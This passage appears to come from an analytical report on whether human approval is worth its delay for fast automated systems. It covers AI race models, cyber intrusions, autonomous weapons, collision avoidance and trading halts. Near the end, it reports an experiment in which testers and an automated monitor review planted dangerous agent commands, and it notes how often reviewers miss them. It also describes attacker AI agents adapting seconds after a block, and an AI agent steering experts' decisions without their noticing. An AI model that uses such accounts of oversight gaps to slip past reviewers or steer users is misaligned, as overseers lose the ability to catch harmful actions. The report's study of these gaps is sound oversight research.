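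The finding about information depends on their assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, the risk is lower when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless a small lead is nearly enough to decide the race. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while rivals that discover they are close cut safety sharply. A firm that learns its competitor needs an hour to place an order can let its manager take 20 minutes. If it learns that the competitor needs 21 minutes, it may tell the manager to hurry.

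Uncertainty about a rival can also drive an unnecessary race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how much progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

People in experiments also seem to react strongly to what a rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe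 option. They were considerably more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so.

Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned either analysis when they designed the experiment. Players' unsafe choices put only themselves at risk, so the game does not show how people would behave if those choices also harmed the rival.

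### When the rival is an attacker

In cyber defence, the rival is an intruder who is already inside the network. Intruders usually try to move from the first machine they control to others, and security companies call the time this takes breakout time. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the average breakout was 65% faster than in the previous year, and that in one intrusion attackers began taking data within four minutes.

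A twenty-minute approval would come before the average breakout if the defenders noticed the intruder immediately, but too late if they took ten minutes to notice. The average doesn't measure how many intruders spread in less than twenty minutes.

Some attackers now use AI agents, which can respond to a defence faster than any person. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, describes an agent inside the network of a healthcare organisation in Argentina, one of at least 15 that the attacker compromised there. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that manages logins. Blocking one route gained the defenders less than half a minute, so an interim action against an adaptive rival may have to cut off its access completely.

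Other intrusions are much slower. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a case in which AI agents helped an attacker do in under ten hours what would previously have taken weeks, which still leaves time for many approvals. By contrast, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's claim that agents can complete full intrusions in minutes, with 26 such attackers or attacks tracked in 30 days.

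*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports on investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant. Some criminals break in and then pass their access to another group, and the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The 22-second figure also measures when the second group gets access, not when it does damage. Across all the investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Where intruders went undetected that long, faster approval would have saved very little time compared with earlier detection.

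All of these timings come from companies that sell security products or services. These companies mainly see their own customers' cases and benefit when customers worry about speed, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast attacks are in general.

Security software can isolate a machine by cutting its network connections, or disable an account that an intruder seems to be using. Organisations can let it do either without waiting for approval. The manufacturers' game does not describe this choice well, because a criminal has no interest in limiting the harm and will not slow down in return. The defender has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a false alarm. Isolating at once is better than waiting for an answer if

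(chance of a real attack) × (harm prevented by not waiting) > (chance of a false alarm) × (harm from isolating by mistake)

Suppose that waiting for approval during a real attack would do 100 units of harm. Wrongly isolating an office laptop does 1 unit, because an employee loses some working time, so the software should isolate it if the chance of a real attack is above 1%. Wrongly isolating a hospital server that holds patient records might do 200 units, which raises the threshold to 67%.

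Even with accurate software, the chance that an alarm is real can be well below 67%. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines and an intruder controls one of them. If the software detects 99% of real intrusions and wrongly flags one clean machine in a thousand, it will raise about ten false alarms, and each alarm will have about a 9% chance of being real. The software should then isolate laptops immediately but ask before isolating the server. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why one organisation may need different rules for different machines.

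After the software isolates a laptop, a person still has to decide when it can reconnect. That delay keeps an employee waiting but doesn't give an intruder more time to spread. But an attacker who learns the rule may trigger false alarms so that the software locks out the staff who would respond to the real attack. Limiting how many machines or accounts the software can shut off without approval would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the response to a real widespread attack.

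### Does speed make autonomy unavoidable?

Some leaders treat speed as decisive. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, who said in early 2026 that winning required the armed forces to "accelerate like hell". Taken further, the argument is that anyone who keeps a person in the loop will lose to a rival who does not, so every side will eventually have to let machines act alone. This reasoning leads both manufacturers to skip review. It depends on the same conditions: a rival is present, acting first wins, and the expected harm from a mistake is less than the gain.

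Many decisions do not meet these conditions. Most deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues could take minutes or longer to return results. Even during a fast cyberattack, isolating a laptop may be urgent, but rebuilding the network or telling customers about stolen data can wait for a person's approval. An organisation can therefore automate the urgent step and still require approval for the others.

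Speed can also make a conflict worse by accident. The Lowy Institute article describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Suppose the American ships blockading Cuba had carried weapons that would automatically fire at any Soviet ship crossing the line. If the Soviet leaders had believed this, they might have been less willing to cross, since no American could have stopped the weapons from firing at the last moment. But they might have thought it was a bluff, and a technical fault could have started the shooting. In terms of the manufacturers' game, a risk of war could raise the expected harm above the threshold where acting first is no longer worthwhile. But a government that failed to recognise that risk in time, or underestimated it, would still choose to act first.

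Rivals can also agree to slow down. In the manufacturers' game, an agreement can enforce itself if the firms expect to compete again. Suppose each firm asks as long as the other does, and acts in every later round if it discovers that the other has skipped review. A firm that cheats gets 6 instead of 5 until its rival finds out, and −3 in every round after that. If *δ* is the chance of another round and the rival takes *k* rounds to find out, cheating does not pay as long as

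*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/9

If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the agreement can survive a delay of up to 20 rounds in discovering a breach. If the chance is 50%, it can survive a delay of only three rounds. Letting the other firm inspect approval records would shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm that gets too far ahead of safety research exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is high enough, they can, however long each takes to see the other's progress. In between, they may be able to, but only if each sees the other's progress quickly.

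Seeing a rival's choices sooner does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they stop and that suspect their rival may never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped.

Public statements by AI companies suggest that some would accept such a deal. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant what they said, they are in an easier position than the manufacturers, who would gain by acting even if their rival was certain to ask.

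An agreement may also need to offer something to the side that is behind. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer, because each side would lose by leaving it. A hospital has nothing comparable to offer a criminal who is already in its network, so it has to decide in advance which actions its software can take without human approval.

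## How do people supervise machines that must act in seconds?

Armed forces, airlines and stock exchanges have long used machines that must act before a person could approve each action. Many of these machines have a "human on the loop", meaning they act unless a supervisor stops them. Investigators have reconstructed the machines' worst failures almost second by second, which shows what the supervisors could still do.

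### Air defence

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is perhaps 25 kilometres from a ship. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, it arrives 83 seconds later, and at three times that speed it arrives in 28 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together and the crew needs ten seconds to assess each one, the assessments take 80 seconds. The crew would barely finish before the slower missiles arrived and would run out of time against the faster ones.

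Many warships carry a radar-guided gun as a last defence against missiles. The American version, Phalanx, can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew has set it to automatic. Its effective range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a slower missile crosses in five seconds. Waiting for the crew to approve firing would use up most of that time.

Larger American warships also have Aegis, a system that links radar to longer-range missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how crews set it up in advance. They write rules that define a threat by characteristics such as a detected object's speed, height and direction, then choose how much the system may do in response. In most modes a person still has to order each launch. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at anything that fits the rules unless someone intervenes.

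Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless the operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. One aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

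The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this kind of missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the software. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little contact with anyone who could have corrected them. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The delay would then have improved the decision even without a better reviewer, but a crew facing a real missile could have died waiting.

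On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet. Scharre recounts that the unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers in case they had to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby status had kept it from firing. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired, although nobody had ordered it to shoot.

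The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in a 2005 report. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights in 30 days, within range of about 60 Patriot units. The board noted that this created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen. It also found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

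In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for much of his career, blamed the failures on designers, who automated tasks without working out what role this left for the crew, and on the Army, which trained crews too little to supervise the result. Operators could watch a screen for hours with nothing to do, then have seconds to recognise that the computer was wrong. Putting the system back in semi-automatic mode would not by itself fix this. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire, but they had almost nothing to go on except the computer's classification.

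People have also made fatal mistakes when the computer's data was correct. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

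In February 1991, according to a later Pentagon report on the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx close-in gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. The crew had set the mode to deal with missiles, but nothing in it prevented the gun from firing towards a friendly ship.

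### What the Pentagon's rules require

Directive 3000.09 sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the January 2023 version as the first major update since 2012. He led the working group that drafted the original.

Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The category covers operator-supervised systems, where someone can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system may engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous systems with having a human in the loop and operator-supervised systems with having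 a human on the loop.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders and operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. The controls must also make clear which actions the person has to perform and which the system will, a requirement that addresses the confusion behind the Hornet's loss.

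Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the armed forces start using them. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". As in the missile example, such attacks can arrive too quickly for a person to respond or include too many missiles for the crew to assess one by one. The exempt systems may select only equipment as targets, not people.

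The exemption removes only the senior review. Exempt systems still have to allow for human judgement, pass realistic tests and undergo a legal review. For weapons that need the senior review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

The exemption has widened. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied it to the defence of crewed bases and platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and allowed a base's defences to be located away from it. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The wider exemption matters more as the number of uncrewed vehicles grows, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a new drone command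 to begin operating by October 2027. Defending a crewed ship protects the people aboard, which can justify a higher risk of a wrong shot than defending a cheap drone can.

A military can keep a weapon under tighter human control than the weapon needs to operate. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. This requires a working radio link, because without one the drone cannot request approval and nobody can stop it.

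Public statements can also make the directive sound stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this in the usual sense of the phrase, since it explicitly provides for weapons that engage targets without further operator input. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon and remains responsible for it, which is a real form of control but differs from approving each target.

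### The rewrite and the Senate's proposal

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action as needed, but it doesn't state how quickly anyone must be able to act. The rewrite was still pending in late July, when Just Security urged the Pentagon to clarify the existing categories rather than replace them.

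The category "specific target group" needs clarifying. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the original order allows the drones to search the area for individual tanks. The commander's judgement was about a formation that no longer exists, so a limit that was precise at launch has become vague.

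The annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June would put more of this into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons would need to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it generally supports wider use of autonomous weapons.

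The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, telling it to update its directive while considering many of the same issues. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's bill the week before to protest the war in Iran, not the rules on autonomy. The House had also tied its bill to a disputed voting law that had stalled in the Senate, so neither set of provisions had a clear route to becoming law that summer.

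Neither the current directive nor the Senate's text sets a number or a test for "appropriate" human judgement. Just Security notes that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the situation. A fixed minimum of, say, 30 seconds for human review would rule out any defence against the faster missile in the earlier example. But without any measure, a supervisor with two seconds to intervene and one with two minutes can both appear to satisfy the rule. The Senate's list would at least require designers to include a means of intervening, but not to show that an operator could use it in time.

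### Collision avoidance

When an airliner is at risk of a midair collision, a machine decides how to avoid it and the pilot usually carries out the decision. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, if one comes too close, issues an advisory telling the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach, depending on altitude. TCAS is designed on the assumption that the pilot will start to respond within five seconds.

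A standard climb advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If an advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the pilot responds after five seconds, the aircraft gains about 500 feet, ignoring the time it takes to change speed. A pilot who takes ten seconds gains 375 feet. Asking a controller for permission first could easily use up the remaining time.

The collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on two converging aircraft coordinate, so that if one tells its pilot to climb, the other does not do the same. This makes disobeying TCAS especially dangerous. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen, Germany. Germany's air accident investigators reported in 2004 that a controller, working alone, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew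 obeyed TCAS, the Russian crew obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller could not see the TCAS advisories to either crew, so he gave his instruction with less information than the system had. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, then clarified that pilots must follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

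Requiring people to obey a machine does not guarantee that they will. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) examined radar records of how pilots around Boston responded to climb advisories. Only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as the system assumes. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe, but they could have been looking at the wrong aircraft or failed to realise that the other pilot was following a matching advisory.

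Airbus removed much of this delay by letting the autopilot fly the advisory, starting with the A380 in 2009. Pilots no longer have to act within five seconds. They watch for anything the aircraft does wrong and can disconnect the autopilot at any moment. The manoeuvre usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, which the crew can reverse once the other aircraft has passed.

Some fighter jets have systems that can take control without waiting for the pilot, who may be unable to respond to a warning. A tight turn can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot lose consciousness. In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot rolled it upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too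 close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers ranked avoiding harm first, avoiding interference with the pilot second, and preventing crashes third. The system therefore waits until a capable pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can override a recovery or turn the system off. By 2019, the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. These saves are strong evidence that the system works, because investigators can compare each recorded dive with the crash that would have followed.

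An override is much less useful if the pilot does not understand what the machine is doing. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and 346 people died in the crashes. Pilots could override the software by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing relied on this override as a safeguard without good evidence that ordinary crews could use it in time. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within four seconds, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

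### Trading

Computers on stock markets trade in thousandths of a second, so no person approves each order. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

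As prices fell, fast-trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. The exchange operator disputed that this one order deserved so much of the blame, but the people who set the program's limit had clearly tied it to a measure, trading volume, that rose during a panic.

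The exchange's software stopped the fall in the futures market without a human decision. At 2:45:28 pm, after prices had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes, it halted trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Individual shares had no such pause, and some traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

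Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, shows how long people can take to stop a fault even when they are present. On 1 August 2012, it started using new software meant for eight servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one. Orders reaching that server activated an old, faulty function that kept buying and selling. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

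The firm's staff had chances to intervene. The system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them. When trading began, engineers could not find the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses. In a ten-minute emergency, acting on a guess about the cause can do more harm than stopping everything.

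Knight had set a $2 million position limit for the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, a connected limit would have been triggered in less than one second.

An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, and Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. European rules in effect since 2018 also require algorithmic trading firms to have a kill switch, which cancels all their unfilled orders at once. The checks can stop an error before it reaches the market. The kill switch depends on someone noticing the problem and deciding to use it, so it is better suited to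 a loss that builds over minutes.

Exchanges also stop the whole market automatically. Under rules in force since 2013, trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. A separate rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds. Unlike an ordinary veto window, these halts give people time to find out what is happening.

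Trading halts can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, the single-share rule produced 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC research note. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were halted. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt at a 5% fall and a close for the day at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The limits closed the market twice in four days, and the authorities abandoned them.

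A mistake at the bank Citigroup in May 2022 shows how a fixed limit compares with human approval. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the software displayed a warning that the trader could dismiss. The warning contained 711 messages, of which only the first 18 were visible, and the trader dismissed it. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

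### Setting the limits beforehand

In all three fields, people have moved much of their judgement from the single action to the limits within which the machine acts:

| | Air defence | Collision avoidance | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to a few minutes | 15 to 35 seconds for an airliner, much less near the ground | Thousandths of a second per order, minutes for a growing loss |
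| What the machine may do alone | Fire at tracks that fit preset rules | Fly a short climb, descent or pull-up | Trade within limits, block orders, halt a market |
| What the person can still do | Change the mode, hold fire, stop later shots | Disconnect the system and take over | Cancel orders or use a kill switch |
| How it has failed | Wrong classifications that crews trusted | Pilots opposed an advisory, or could not counter a faulty system in time | Limits were missing, disconnected or badly chosen |

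Limiting in advance when a machine may act is a form of pre-authorisation, and a well-chosen limit can prevent more mistakes than a hurried veto. In the following example, only the numbers of flights and missiles are real. Suppose that a missile battery in automatic mode would wrongly shoot down one friendly flight in 20,000. Over a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, it would shoot down about two friendly aircraft. Now suppose that commanders allow automatic mode only when they have warning of an attack, and that these periods include a tenth of the flights but 90% of the missiles. The expected number of friendly losses falls to 0.2, and automatic mode still covers about eight of the nine missiles. Commanders can set this limit hours ahead, whereas operators reviewing each shot would have to catch 90% of the wrong ones in the seconds before launch to get the same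 reduction.

Limiting automatic mode to warning periods works only if it separates real threats from false ones. If friendly aircraft are equally common during warnings and at other times, the limit cuts mistakes in proportion to the time it cuts from automatic mode. But if the air force sends up its fighters whenever there is a warning, the battery will be in automatic mode when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

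As with isolating a laptop or a hospital server, the limits need to be stricter where a mistake does more harm. An unnecessary five-second pause in trading is almost harmless, and an unnecessary climb of 500 feet is usually a minor inconvenience. Both leave people free to decide what to do next. A missile launch can be reversed only within seconds, if at all, but not firing may also be irreversible.

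Limits also go out of date. The Patriot's criteria covered missiles that the crew was unlikely to encounter in Iraq, and Knight's old function had been unused for years. Somebody has to compare the limits with what the machines encounter. Halts, recordings and near-miss reports make this possible, which is a good argument for the incident collection in the Senate's bill. Reviewers can spend weeks on those reports, and they can correct an error in every machine at once.

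### Is the supervision real?

Critics object that a person supervising a machine this fast often has only nominal control. An operator who has five seconds and sees only the computer's classification has no independent basis for overruling it. The person's presence can reassure the public and make a design look compliant without preventing any mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

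The Patriot cases support much of this criticism. One crew approved a wrong classification, and the other did not realise that it had allowed the system to fire. Using human judgement to set limits beforehand does not fully answer the criticism, because engineers may have written the rules years earlier without knowing where the battery would be, and the commander who chose the mode may not have known how broad those rules were. Such limits are also weakest in unanticipated situations, which the directive itself lists among the ways these weapons can fail, along with human error, software faults and jamming (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

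Defenders of these designs can reply that people can control a machine without having a veto over each action. The clearest case is an F-16 pilot who has lost consciousness and cannot supervise the recovery. The system still does what the pilot would want, because engineers tested it against thousands of situations and restricted it to one manoeuvre that is almost never wrong when it begins. An attentive supervisor with a one-second veto would add very little. By the same reasoning, a ship's captain who switches on a close-in gun for ten minutes, in a known area with no friendly aircraft nearby, has made a real decision about the use of force.

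This reply is convincing when the limits are narrow, people have tested them in realistic conditions, and whoever sets them knows what the machine will do. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a large area for any tank, because the drone may meet too many situations to test and the commander cannot foresee most of them. The reply also doesn't justify counting a last-second veto as a safeguard. Boeing mistakenly relied on a reaction that its own tests had cast doubt on.

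Designers could check whether a veto window is long enough by measuring how long trained operators take to notice an error, understand it and stop the machine, in conditions as confusing as a real emergency. Suppose 95% of them can do this within 12 seconds, but the veto window is only five. The operator may still be able to stop the second shot or the next thousand orders, and the design should make that easy. But the operator can't be relied on to stop the first action, so the machine's testing, limits and approval for use should be as strict for that action as if nobody were watching.

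## How much protection does a quick approval give?

Waiting for a person is worthwhile only if the person catches enough mistakes. In the restart example, an administrator who always answered correctly justified a wait of 7.9 minutes, and one who approved everything justified no wait. Experiments show that real reviewers can fall far short of always answering correctly.

### Planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers the company hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

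Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews an agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

If the administrator approved every good restart and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, the gain from asking would fall from 0.396 to 0.054, and the break-even wait would be about 65 seconds. At a catch rate of 5%, the break-even wait would be 24 seconds. A careless reviewer may answer quickly, but that would shorten the twenty-minute approval described earlier by at most four minutes.

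The results also suggest that an inattentive person adds little protection beyond the automated check. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to people at their own jobs. The testers had no project of their own to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covered a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Nine studies in the survey found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who had no stake in the decisions and an incentive to finish quickly. The evidence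 for the bias was much weaker when experts did their usual kind of work. But Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and the command was meant to be obvious.

Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect who was still answering, since a tester who approves everything without reading will reach the fiftieth request sooner than a careful one. But fatigue is a plausible cause too, and software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that it affects how closely they monitor an agent.

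Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for confirmation make people careless, but noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent verification of the company's security claims.

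Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, and because an AI model graded the harm.

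### Why people approve mistakes

People can miss errors even when they are alert and well trained. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. "Management by consent" is an aviation term for keeping a human in the loop. Each scenario contained a conflict, either because the instruction included incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

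The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour. A pilot who expects a change of altitude may check for that but not for an unexpected change of speed.

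Giving the supervisor a veto instead does not remove this difficulty. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this arrangement, known as management by exception, with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They described a dilemma in which a supervisor who steps in early may interrupt something harmless, while one who waits for clear evidence has less time to act. Requiring consent stops the system from acting when the supervisor is absent, but not when the supervisor reviews a proposal and wrongly accepts it.

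Designers of military systems have faced the same problem. Cummings tested a simple decision aid for the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles and found that it could lead to automation bias. She also analyzed the operators' task and identified parts that designers should not automate.

Time pressure does not always make people follow a machine's errors more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of specialists who examine tissue samples, it had no significant effect on how often they showed automation bias. But when the specialists did follow bad advice, their performance seemed to suffer more under time pressure. Across all the cases, AI advice also seemed to reduce the harm from hurrying. Average performance can therefore improve while the worst mistakes become more serious.

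Experts can also defer to an agent without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause-and-effect analysis to study a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

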